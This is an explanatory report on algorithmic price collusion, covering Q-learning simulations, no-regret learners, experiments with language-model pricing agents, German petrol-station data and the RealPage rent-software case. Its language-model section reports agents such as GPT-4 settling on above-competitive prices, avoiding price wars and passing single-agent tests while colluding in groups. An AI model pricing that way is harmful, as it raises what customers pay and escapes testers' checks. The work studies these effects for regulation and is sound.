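With 25 possible prices, almost no run ended that way. The two programs undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle restarted. The same program always made this costly jump, and its rival profited more from it. Average prices still stayed above the competitive level, so high prices in Klein's market did not depend on a short list of possible prices, even though retaliation did.

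### How long it takes, and with which settings

These programs learn slowly. At the midpoint of Calvano's settings, a session took 850,000 rounds on average, which is about eight years if prices change every five minutes and more than 2,300 years if they change daily.

Den Boer and colleagues use the two-price market to explain the delay. While a rival still picks most of its prices at random, keeping a high price does nothing to keep the rival's price high. The simple rule described earlier becomes stable only when random choices fall below 29% of rounds. By then both programs usually charge the low price, and they can learn the advantage of a shared high price only if both try it at once. In one set of simulations, the chance of both trying it was about 2% per round at round 12,308, when the rule first became stable, and less than 0.01% by round 40,000.

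They also argue that the extra profit arrives too late to matter. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1% to its total discounted profit. Until then, the programs choose nearly every price at random, and they earn more than the competitive profit only because the average price on Calvano's list is 1.70. With a list centred on the competitive price, random pricing would earn over a fifth less than the competitive profit.

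This second argument assumes that the firm values its own future profit using the same discount factor, 0.95, as the update rule. But a firm that changes its prices every minute still cares about next year's profit, and it could treat 0.95 as just another software setting. It could not safely replace 0.95 with a more realistic figure, though, because den Boer and colleagues found that the profit gain fell as the discount factor came very close to 1.

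Calvano and colleagues concede that the time scale of learning is an open problem, but reply that prices begin to rise long before learning is complete. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation before using them. To test whether this training would carry over to a new partner, the researchers separated trained pairs and matched each program with a different one. The average profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to its old level. This gives their reply only limited support, because a tenth of several hundred thousand rounds is still a long time.

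*Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, describes simulations by Hettich in which pricing programs that estimate values with a neural network raised prices above the competitive level sooner than ordinary Q-learning programs did, though their final profits were slightly lower. Profits stayed slightly above the competitive level even with ten sellers. However, when a fast learner competed against a slow one, it exploited the slow one instead of colluding with it.

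Results also depend on the settings. In den Boer's two-price market, a little under half of the sessions ended with the sellers using rules that punished price cuts and that neither seller could improve on. The share fell to 16% when exploration faded ten times faster and to 1% when it faded a hundred times faster. Calvano's results look less sensitive to the settings. The profit gain was still 70% with 100 possible prices instead of 15, 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, and above 70% with different starting estimates.

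The objection that a sensible rival would use a different program is harder to answer. Den Boer and colleagues tested Q-learning against Exp3, a well-known method that ignores the rival's past prices and gradually shifts towards prices that have earned good profits. They measured profit on a scale like Calvano's, but counted all rounds and discounted later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners scored 0.49 each. When one seller switched to Exp3, its score rose to 0.62 and the other's fell to 0.26. The positive scores come from the list of prices and do not indicate collusion, but the gain from switching gives a seller a good reason to abandon Q-learning.

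The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* notes that the sellers would have to use the same method with the same settings and prices, and start at the same moment. It argues that this much matching suggests an explicit cartel agreement. That inference is too strong, since two sellers could match by buying the same product and keeping its default settings. But *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that sellers commonly use Q-learning. The simulations therefore show that tacit collusion between independent programs is possible, but provide very little evidence of how often it happens.

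### Strategy or failed exploration?

A program can also keep its price high by mistake. It may try a lower price a few times while its rival is also experimenting with low prices, earn little, and stop choosing that price because it now estimates the return to be poor. If the program then explores less and less, it may never learn that the same cut would be profitable against a rival that has settled at a high price. Both sellers can get stuck at high prices this way, even if neither program punishes price cuts.

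Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied programs that operate batteries, buying and selling a good they can store. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, which Abada and Lambin attribute to imperfect exploration. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, found that more thorough exploration made such programs compete, so more sophisticated software might lower prices. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, in a broad class of pricing games, Q-learners can settle on fixed prices above the competitive level once they stop experimenting, and gives a minimum probability that this happens.

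Den Boer and colleagues add that a forced price cut can give a false impression of punishment. In their example, sellers A and B both normally charge 1.93. If A alone is forced to cut its price to 1.47, A's rule is to repeat that price in the next round, and B's rule is to charge 1.47 in that round too. Both then return to 1.93. A loses money overall, so the pattern looks like a punishment that keeps prices high.

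But A's rule never responds to a price cut by B. B could charge 1.47 in every round and earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, and it keeps its price high only because it has not learned this. A test that forces each seller in turn to cut its price would reveal A's failure to respond, although more complicated pairs might still pass.

Calvano and colleagues found stronger evidence than the forced cut by calculating, for each session, each program's best possible reply to its rival's final rule. In 505 of the 1,000 sessions of their main experiment, both programs were using a best reply, and the average profit gain in those sessions was 85%. Neither program in those sessions could have profited from cutting its price, so the rival's reaction must have made cutting unprofitable. In the remaining sessions, at least one program could have done better, though usually not by much.

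Replying to other critics in *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguish "genuine" collusion, which relies on rewards and punishments, from "spurious" collusion, in which programs fail to find a profitable price cut. They maintain that programs that explore at random learn the genuine kind. Their figures and den Boer's both suggest that this is right for about half of the sessions and doubtful for the rest. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedy differs. More exploration should correct spurious collusion, while a program that has correctly learned that its rival retaliates against price cuts may keep charging high prices.

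### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can also stay high when neither seller threatens the other and both pursue their own profit sensibly.

In the simplest model, one buyer arrives each round, will pay up to 1, and buys from the cheaper of two sellers. Goods cost nothing to supply, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. The first seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns on average at least as much as the best fixed price would have. The second seller arrives later and looks for a profitable way to sell against that algorithm. It may simply draw prices at random from a fixed list, without looking at the first seller's prices, so it cannot make threats.

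Suppose the second seller charges 1.00 in 40% of rounds and 0.35 in the other 60%. The first seller could charge 0.34, win every round and earn 0.34 per round. If it charges 0.99, it wins only 40% of rounds but earns an average of about 0.40 per round, so it learns to charge 0.99. The second seller then sells at 0.35 in 60% of rounds and earns an average of 0.21 per round. Together they take about 0.61 from the average buyer, in a market where competition should have driven the price almost to zero.

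Numerical evidence from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues indicates that a better mix of prices brings the average to at least 2/e, or about 0.74, of the monopoly price. The theorem applies when the first seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other uses any policy that earns at least as much as random pricing. For a stricter class of learners, they also found a pair of policies where neither seller would gain by switching to any other policy. These high prices therefore need not come from a failure to optimise.

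The model is very simple, and the proven fractions are smaller than 0.74, but the result matters for regulation. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that some families of learning algorithms provably reach competitive prices when all sellers use them, so a regulator might want to require them. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the requirement has to bind every seller. In their simplest model, prices become competitive when both sellers use certain common no-regret methods, but if only one does, its rival's search for profit can push prices close to the monopoly level.

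Pricing programs can also reach high prices without using rivals' prices. Collecting those prices costs money, so some programs estimate demand only from their own prices and sales. *When AI is Used to Set Prices* (INFORMS, 2021) reports research showing that such programs can drift towards monopoly prices. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) examines when this happens and whether it lasts.

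In one example, a seller's average sales are 2.5 − (its own price) + 0.4 × (its rival's price). The competitive price is about 1.56, and the price that maximises joint revenue is about 2.08. If both sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together, a seller that raises its price by 1 loses one unit of sales from its own increase and gains 0.4 from its rival's, for a net loss of 0.6. A program that ignores the rival therefore underestimates how sensitive customers are to its price, and fits the line 2.5 − 0.6 × (price). The best price on that line is 2.5 / 1.2, or 2.08, which is the price a cartel would choose. If the two prices vary independently, the program estimates the effect of its own price correctly, and both sellers end up at 1.56.

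Where prices settle therefore depends on how the sellers experiment. Wu and Zeevi find that when sellers gradually stop experimenting, prices can settle at many different levels, depending on chance. In simulations where both sellers reduced their experimentation at the same rate, most markets ended above the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. If both keep experimenting by a constant amount, prices converge to the competitive level, but the experiments continue to cost both sellers some revenue.

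Wu and Zeevi conclude that sellers cannot reliably collude by ignoring their rivals. A seller that includes its rival's price in its demand model earns more than one that does not, so each has a reason to switch, and prices become competitive once both have switched. This is reassuring where sellers can compare and change methods, but less so where they rely on the same supplier's software, since their exploration rates would then quite likely be equal.

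### What a test of one algorithm would show

A tester who ran one of Calvano's Q-learning programs against a rival with a fixed price would see what looks like healthy competition. Klein notes that a single Q-learner is theoretically guaranteed to find the best reply to a rival whose strategy never changes, provided it explores enough and adjusts its learning rate suitably. The best reply to a rival that always charges the competitive price of 1.47 is to charge about the same, and the best reply to one that always charges 1.93 is to undercut it at about 1.66.

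Against a rival that picks from the list at random, the best price is 1.58, whatever the rival charged last. This is a little above the competitive price because the random rival charges 1.70 on average. Learning to retaliate would not raise the program's profit, because nothing it does affects the rival's next price. A tester would see a program that pursues its owner's profit and undercuts an expensive competitor, and would have no obvious reason to reject it.

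Testing a program that has already learned to keep prices high would not necessarily reveal the problem. When Calvano and colleagues changed the programs' partners, the figure fell from 85% to about 20%, which shows that high prices depended largely on what two particular programs had learned about each other. A tester who supplied a new partner would at first see prices much closer to the competitive level.

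Programs that ignore their rivals' prices would also pass tests against a rival whose price is fixed or random. Such a price does not move with the program's own, so the program's estimate of customers' price sensitivity is right on average. But its demand model still leaves out the rival's price, which plainly affects sales, and its owner could know this without knowing anything about the other seller's software. The owner could also know that a Q-learner explores too little, although one that explores enough to find the best reply to a fixed rival may still explore too little when the rival is learning too.

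The no-regret learner is the hardest to judge. If its test rival picks prices uniformly between 0 and 1, the learner settles near 0.5, half the monopoly price, because a price of p wins a fraction 1 − p of the rounds and the average revenue, p × (1 − p), is largest at 0.5. This is a mild form of the effect that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe, though a tester might well blame it on the artificial rival. Running two copies together would reveal that Calvano's Q-learners keep prices high, but two copies of a common no-regret method would settle on competitive prices. The tester would then approve a program that helps to keep prices high as soon as a different kind of rival enters the market.

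## Language models that set prices

Calvano's Q-learning programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices high, so most sellers would not have the patience to use them. A language model needs no such training, so a seller can give it a few sentences of instructions and have it set prices immediately. In experiments since 2024, groups of these agents have often reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds.

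### Two copies of GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed language models in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. They first tested each of five models as the only seller. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three runs, so they used it for the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024.

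A separate copy of GPT-4 set each seller's price for 300 rounds. Each copy received the product's cost, a price that no customer would exceed, its notes from the previous round, and both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 rounds. The copies could not exchange messages, and nobody told them how demand worked or that the rival was a program.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. In both, they told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies, without mentioning collusion or retaliation. In the first (the profit wording), they added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second (the undercutting wording), they allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

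Each version ran 21 times, and the results are averages over the last 50 rounds. With the undercutting wording, the average price was 1.69, about 15% above the competitive price, and the profit gain was about 55%. With the profit wording, prices were considerably higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

The undercutting wording added no new information for the agents. Fish and colleagues asked agents with each wording whether a lower price than the competitor's would usually sell more, and all 20 answers from each group were yes. Wording also affected profits in auctions where the highest bidder won and paid its own bid. Agents reminded that lower bids cost less made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents reminded that higher bids win more often.

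### Why the agents avoided price cuts

Of roughly 88,000 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. But a model's stated reasons may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether such sentences affected the prices the agents set. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and had it set the price again.

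Over 3,024 trials, planting a sentence about worry over price wars in the model's plans raised its price by 0.039 on average. Planting a sentence about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both edits erased the model's other notes, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The plans affect prices, but 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so worry about price wars is probably only part of the explanation for high prices.

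The evidence that agents retaliated is weaker. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent's predicted cut in the next round was about 0.01 with the profit wording and 0.002 with the undercutting wording, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Calvano's programs retaliated much more strongly.

Fish and colleagues also paired an agent given the profit wording with one given the undercutting wording. Both priced above the competitive level, but the second charged less and earned more. This suggests that agents with the profit wording were passing up profitable price cuts, which would make some of their high prices "spurious" collusion in Calvano's sense.

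### What newer models do

GPT-4 is long out of date. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the profit wording. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43%. Prices were therefore still high after two years of progress in models, although GPT-5.2 now has successors too. The results from comparing wordings and from planting sentences still come only from GPT-4.

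Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tried both wordings on DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit wording again led to higher prices than the undercutting wording, but prices were lower than with GPT-4. About 76% of runs with the profit wording ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% of runs with the undercutting wording. The undercutting wording had produced a 15% markup with GPT-4, but with DeepSeek-V3.1 the average price was below the competitive price.

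Agents can also avoid competing without directly raising prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of each of two products to sell, and they divided the market between themselves. The agents used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both now superseded.

### Differences in patience and information

Two copies of one model with identical instructions are unusually similar sellers. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that high prices depend on this similarity. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model they could run on their own machines, in the same market. They ran each combination of sellers ten times. Each run ended when prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

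Each agent's instructions included a discount factor. Two patient agents, with a factor of 0.95, settled at an average price of 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price. Two impatient agents, told to value only the current round's profit, settled at 1.47. A patient agent and an impatient one settled at 1.62.

Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience weaken collusion. However, the midpoint between the two matched pairs' prices is 1.64, almost exactly the mixed pair's price. Replacing a patient seller with an impatient one lowers the price, but the difference in patience between the sellers seems to have almost no additional effect.

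Their smaller check on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per combination, supports the claim even less. Two patient agents charged 2.31, two impatient ones 1.05, and a mixed pair 2.00, well above the midpoint of 1.68. At 2.31, nearly two-thirds of customers would buy nothing, and each seller would earn about 0.24. The mixed pair's price is closer to what a cartel would choose, since each seller would earn about 0.33, close to the monopoly profit of 0.34.

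Information had a clearer effect. When one of two patient DeepSeek agents could not see its rival's prices, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. Keppo and colleagues explain this with a model in which a seller that detects a price cut charges the competitive price forever after. A cut is then unprofitable if the discount factor is at least

G / (G + ρ × L)

Here G is the one-round gain from cutting the price, L is the profit lost in each later round, and ρ is the chance that the rival detects the cut. In the two-price example from the previous section, G is 0.0304 and L is 0.1146. The threshold is 0.21 if detection is certain and 0.73 if the chance of detection is one in ten.

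For a seller with a discount factor of 0.95, even a 2% chance of detection would make cutting its price unprofitable. The agent without price data could still see its own sales, which fall when a rival undercuts it, so the model does not really predict such a large effect. A run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail suggests a simpler explanation. The agent without price data kept its price at 1.60 whatever happened, and the other settled just below it at 1.55.

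Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient agent with a Q-learning program. Prices never settled, and they say that the difference between the two agents disrupts collusion entirely. But when the Q-learning program kept learning, the lower of the two final prices still averaged 1.58, about the same as in the pair with unequal information. Pairing the model with a smaller version of itself had little effect, with an average price of 1.78.

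### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 11% above the competitive level with four sellers and 3% above it with five. These percentages are too low because they use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, and the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. The competitive price p in each market satisfies p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − q), where q is each seller's share of all potential customers.

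| Sellers | Competitive price | Price in the experiment | Excess over competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.51 | 15% |

With three sellers, the average price of 2.00 equals the monopoly price for that market. The five-seller figure averages the lowest price in the final round of each run, so the typical price was higher. Adding sellers made it harder for prices to settle, and having more than three lowered prices, but five sellers were still some way from competing fully.

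### Models from four companies

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, mixed newer models in a market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. These were the companies' cheapest models, run with reasoning off or at its minimum, so stronger models might behave differently. All received the same short instructions, adapted from the profit wording.

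Lee tested 11 combinations of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. Some markets had four copies of one model, some had two copies each of two models, and one had all four models. The table gives the average price that each model charged in the last 50 rounds.

| Model | Only its own copies | With Gemini | With Claude | With GPT | With DeepSeek | All four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
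| Gemini | 2.29 | – | 2.09 | 2.05 | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Claude | 1.91 | 2.07 | – | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.41 |
| GPT | 2.62 | 2.07 | 1.60 | – | 1.63 | 1.36 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.53 | 1.47 | – | 1.42 |

In markets with a single model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. It was −15% for GPT, whose prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying.

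Mixing models had no consistent effect. The market with Gemini and Claude had the highest profit gain, 92%, while the market with all four models reached 2%. Mixed markets averaged 31% and the others 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the four-model market differed clearly from the average of its members' own markets, and that difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests after correction for multiple comparisons.

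The opening prices help to explain the pattern. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices during about the first 30 rounds, but after that they responded to a new undercut with a cut of their own only about one time in five. Prices in a market with Gemini started higher and, when its partner was Claude or DeepSeek, usually stopped falling at a higher level.

Lee seems to disagree with Keppo and colleagues about whether differences between agents weaken collusion, but much of the disagreement comes from their different baselines. Keppo and colleagues compare each mixed pair with the matched patient pair, which already had high prices. Lee compares each mixed market with the average of its members' matched markets. By Lee's standard, mixing had almost no effect in the patience experiment either. Lee also cites Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who found that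 pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as matched pairs.

The studies agree more on who profits, which is the seller with the slightly lower price. When Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, DeepSeek's profit gain was 87% and Gemini's 59%. A seller that keeps its price high lets a rival charge slightly less and sell more. In Fish's experiment, the agent with the undercutting wording likewise earned more than its partner.

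### The data an agent receives

In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), sellers had a much stronger incentive to undercut each other because their products were identical and the cheapest seller won every customer. The study compared two ways of using a language model. A full-history agent received the record of recent rounds, including rivals' prices, and chose one price each round. A summary agent received only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, assigned a probability to each price on a list.

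Pairs of full-history agents kept prices high and left customers with 15% of the total gain from trade. Pairs of summary agents moved close to the competitive price and left customers with 95%.

To find out which difference mattered, Bichler and colleagues returned to Calvano's market and changed one feature at a time, running each version five times. When the agent chose probabilities instead of a price, prices stayed at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history each roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. The last two results support Keppo and colleagues' finding that information matters.

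But hiding prices did not always restore competition. In the market with identical products, Bichler and colleagues paired two Gemini 3 Flash agents, a full-history agent and a summary agent that chose a price every round. The maximum price was 0.36, and competitive prices were below about 0.13. When both agents could see each other's prices, the market price averaged 0.356 over the last 100 rounds. When the summary agent could not see its rival's prices, the average was 0.26, still about twice the competitive level. The summary agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable while its rival's price was high.

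Adding a second summary agent lowered the price to between 0.11 and 0.12. With three full-history agents, the price averaged 0.26, and with four it stayed at the maximum. Each of these mixed or larger markets ran only once, so the results show that these outcomes are possible but give little evidence of how often they occur. Runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra also produced high prices.

### What approval of one agent would miss

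Before their main experiments, Keppo and colleagues gave their DeepSeek model the demand formula and asked it to set a price in a single-round market. The two sellers came within 5% of the competitive price in 46 and 42 of 50 trials. Two patient copies still charged 22% more than the competitive price when they met repeatedly, so a tester could reasonably pass the model on the single-round check and miss this behavior. Asking a model about collusion is no more reliable as a test. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no.

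Running several copies of a model together is a more realistic test, but it can understate or overstate the prices the model will charge alongside other models. In Lee's experiment, a regulator who tested four copies of each model together might approve DeepSeek, at an average price of 1.51, and reject Claude, at 1.91. But DeepSeek charged 1.79 alongside Gemini, and Claude charged 1.41 in the market with all four models. Claude's average fell from 2.07 to 1.59 when its rivals ran DeepSeek instead of Gemini, with no change to Claude or its instructions. A seller cannot control which model its rivals use and may not know which one it is.

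Even a single trial with the right rivals would not be enough, because results varied between runs. Of the 20 runs with all four models, ten ended with prices near the competitive level, seven well above it and three near the monopoly level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that testing a model with one set of instructions, one market or one opponent is insufficient.

Some of these agents were faulty on their own. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. GPT-5 nano never settled on a price against copies of itself, and in two runs the average price fell below cost. An owner could probably have found Gemini's fault by running the model as the only seller, as Fish and colleagues did with GPT-4, and a simple price floor would have prevented GPT-5 nano's losses. DeepSeek had no comparable fault,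 but its price still depended on its rivals.

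## Pricing software in real markets and under competition law

Field evidence on pricing software is scarcer and less certain than the results with Q-learning programs and language models, partly because real prices change for many reasons unrelated to software. The best evidence comes from German petrol stations.

### German petrol stations

German fuel stations have to disclose their prices, so pricing software can track every local rival, and researchers can study the same data. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these data to study how pricing software affected stations' margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost. AI-based pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017.

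The researchers had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred adoption from pricing behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a shorter article with the same title. The researchers measured how often each station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors' changes, and how strongly its prices responded to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

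A station may buy pricing software when its local market is already changing, so comparing adopters directly with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a proxy for the decision made at the brand's headquarters. Headquarters may subsidise new technology for all its stations, and that decision should depend less on conditions around any one of them.

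On this basis, adoption raised margins by about 15%, which would raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to 9.2 cents. Stations with no local competitor saw no such increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. Margins in those markets were almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted it.

The increase did not come immediately. According to Econlife's *Algorithmic Gasoline Prices* (2020), the researchers suggested that the programs needed about a year to learn collusive tactics. This fits tacit collusion, but even at ten price changes a day, a station makes only 3,650 in a year, far too few for programs that learn as slowly as Calvano's. The commercial programs may have learned faster because they were first trained on past prices and sales. Or something other than learning may have caused the delay.

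### Why a lone adopter matters

Assad and colleagues found no increase in margins when the station adopting the software had no competitors, or when only one station in a two-station market adopted it. Software can raise a station's margin without harming competition, for example by forecasting demand better or detecting that drivers on a certain road will pay more in the morning. If this explained the results, margins should have risen in both cases. In the two-station markets, the average margin should have risen by nearly 20%, roughly half the increase when both stations adopted.

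The effect of one station's software therefore seems to depend on whether its rival has software too. Comparing markets where one station adopted it with markets where both did is the closest thing to field evidence of an interaction harm. If a brand had tried the software at one station while a competitor's staff set prices by hand, it would have seen no increase in local margins, and a regulator watching the trial would have had no reason to object.

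The way adopters reacted to their rivals also suggests an interaction. Clark and Ershov report that in markets where every station adopted, stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but their response to price increases did not change. A station that expects this response gains little from cutting its price. The evidence is partly circular, because fast reactions to competitors were one of the signs used to identify adopters. But that sign includes reactions to both increases and cuts, so it does not explain why only the response to cuts changed.

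### What the petrol data cannot settle

Nobody outside the companies knows whether the stations labelled as adopters bought software. A new manager or a new pricing policy at headquarters could also change two of the signs used to identify adopters within a month. Some matches must be due to chance, since every station has some week when its behaviour changed most. But chance matches would be spread across the whole period, and most of the matches fell just when vendors say their products reached the market.

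Random labelling errors would mostly shrink the measured difference between adopters and other stations, so the true effect could be larger than the estimate. Errors connected with competition are more worrying. If two stations ended a price war, for example, both might change their prices less often and react to each other differently. The researchers would then label both as adopters, and their margins would rise because the price war had ended, not because of software. Using headquarters' decisions reduces this problem, although headquarters could have changed other policies at the same time.

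The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In an early working paper, Assad put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% for two-station markets where both adopted. The pattern was the same in both versions, including the lack of any increase when only one of two stations adopted, so it deserves more confidence than any particular percentage.

The data do not show whether competing stations used the same vendor. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If neighbouring stations shared a vendor, the higher margins might come partly from a common product rather than independent programs reacting to one another. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities carry out a census of the software in use, which would help settle this. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any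 fuel brand or software company in their study.

### A fast seller and a slow one

Prices can also rise when only one seller has fast software. Brown and MacKay (2021), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices from five large online retailers. They found that each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, some much more often than others, and that the faster ones seemed to follow rules based on their rivals' prices.

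In the two-price market described earlier, suppose seller A sets its price once a week, while seller B's program checks A's price every hour and matches it. If A charges 1.93, B does too, and each earns 0.3375 per potential customer. If A cuts its price to 1.47, it earns 0.3679 for the hour before B matches the cut and 0.2229 for the other 167 hours of the week. That averages about 0.224, so A keeps its price high.

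Against a rival that also changed its price only once a week, the same cut would have earned A 0.3679 for the whole week. Within a single week, the cut raises A's profit only if B takes longer than about five and a half days to respond. B's program can deter the cut without punishing A or planning ahead, as long as it matches A's price quickly and A knows that it will.

B would earn more by slightly undercutting A than by matching A's price. Suppose B's program instead always picks its most profitable price given A's current one, and both sellers can charge any price. Under the same model of demand, A earns the most by charging about 1.64, and B's program responds with about 1.55. Both prices are above the competitive price of 1.47.

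| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same time | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| A sets its price first, B's program responds | 1.64 | 1.55 | 0.237 | 0.295 |

A can charge more because B's program responds by raising its own price, though by less, so A loses fewer customers than it would to a rival with a fixed price. B earns a larger profit than A, but buying equally fast software would not necessarily help A. If both programs always chose the best reply to the other's current price, prices would fall back to 1.47 and A would earn less than before.

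The rule has to stay in place long enough for A to rely on it. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* explains that retailers often set their software to run once a day or once an hour, which commits them to a pricing rule in the short run. If A doesn't realise that B's program is following A's price, A has no reason to charge more than 1.47.

In the 2023 version of their paper, Brown and MacKay conclude that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, make them differ more between sellers, and worsen the effects of mergers. Their data support the assumptions about speed and reactions, but the conclusion that algorithms raise prices depends on the model. The German data fit this mechanism poorly, since margins did not rise where only one station had adopted an algorithm. But a station whose staff can change prices several times a day may be too fast for the mechanism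 to work.

B's program would do well if tested alone, because it gives the best reply to any fixed price, as a competitive seller should. The harm comes from A's reasonable response to a program that reacts quickly.

### One vendor for competing landlords

Rent-setting software in the United States raises a different problem, because competing landlords use the same company's product. RealPage is the largest supplier of such software for American apartment buildings with five or more homes. The federal government sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers to the case in January 2025.

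According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two RealPage products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, recommended rents to competing landlords using confidential records from the landlords' own management systems. These records included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. A landlord can look up a rival's advertised rents, but would not normally know what the rival's tenants had agreed to pay or how many of its flats were about to become empty.

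The government also objected to "guardrails", rules that overrode the model's ordinary calculations and tended to push rents up. It alleged that landlords using the software discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage organised. RealPage denies wrongdoing, and The Real Deal's *RealPage settles antitrust lawsuit with DOJ* (2025) reports the company's position that the data had historically pushed rents down.

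RealPage and the government reached a settlement in November 2025 that bars the software, with narrow exceptions, from using competitors' confidential data to calculate rents. RealPage may still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from current leases. Its existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state. If the software limits how far a rent can fall, it must limit increases equally, and each landlord must choose the limits. An independent monitor will check compliance for three years.

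One of the exceptions covers new buildings, which may not have the two years of records that the software needs. If the owner has no comparable building, RealPage may borrow another owner's records, but only from a different metropolitan area. This limit keeps landlords in the same area from setting rents using the same borrowed records, which is what the government was trying to prevent.

The settlement includes no fine and no finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States DOJ settles RealPage case* (2025). A judge must approve it. That had apparently not happened by 6 July 2026, since the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for another defendant, the property manager Willow Bridge, still referred to the approval as a future event. RealPage agreed to follow the terms in the meantime.

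Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group). The settling companies deny the allegations, and the court did not decide whether they were true. Some states are still pursuing separate claims against RealPage (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

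If the allegations are right, the fault lay within a single product, RealPage's software. An inspector could have found it by listing the software's inputs and reading its guardrail rules, without running it against any other program. The harm did require several competing landlords, since with only one customer the software would have had no rivals' data to use. But RealPage knew who its customers were and had designed the exchange of data between them. The case is therefore a weak example of harm caused by interactions between sound components.

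Two petrol stations that use independent pricing programs from different vendors can each read the other's public prices, but no company holds both stations' confidential records, so an order to stop sharing data would not affect them. Even for RealPage's customers, the settlement removes only part of the problem. Competing landlords can still use the same software with the same public data, and their rents may still move together because similar programs respond alike.

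### What counts as an agreement

The main American competition statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts have long held that a violation requires some form of agreement. Matching prices alone do not prove one, because they can also come from tacit collusion. A plaintiff needs further evidence, such as conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

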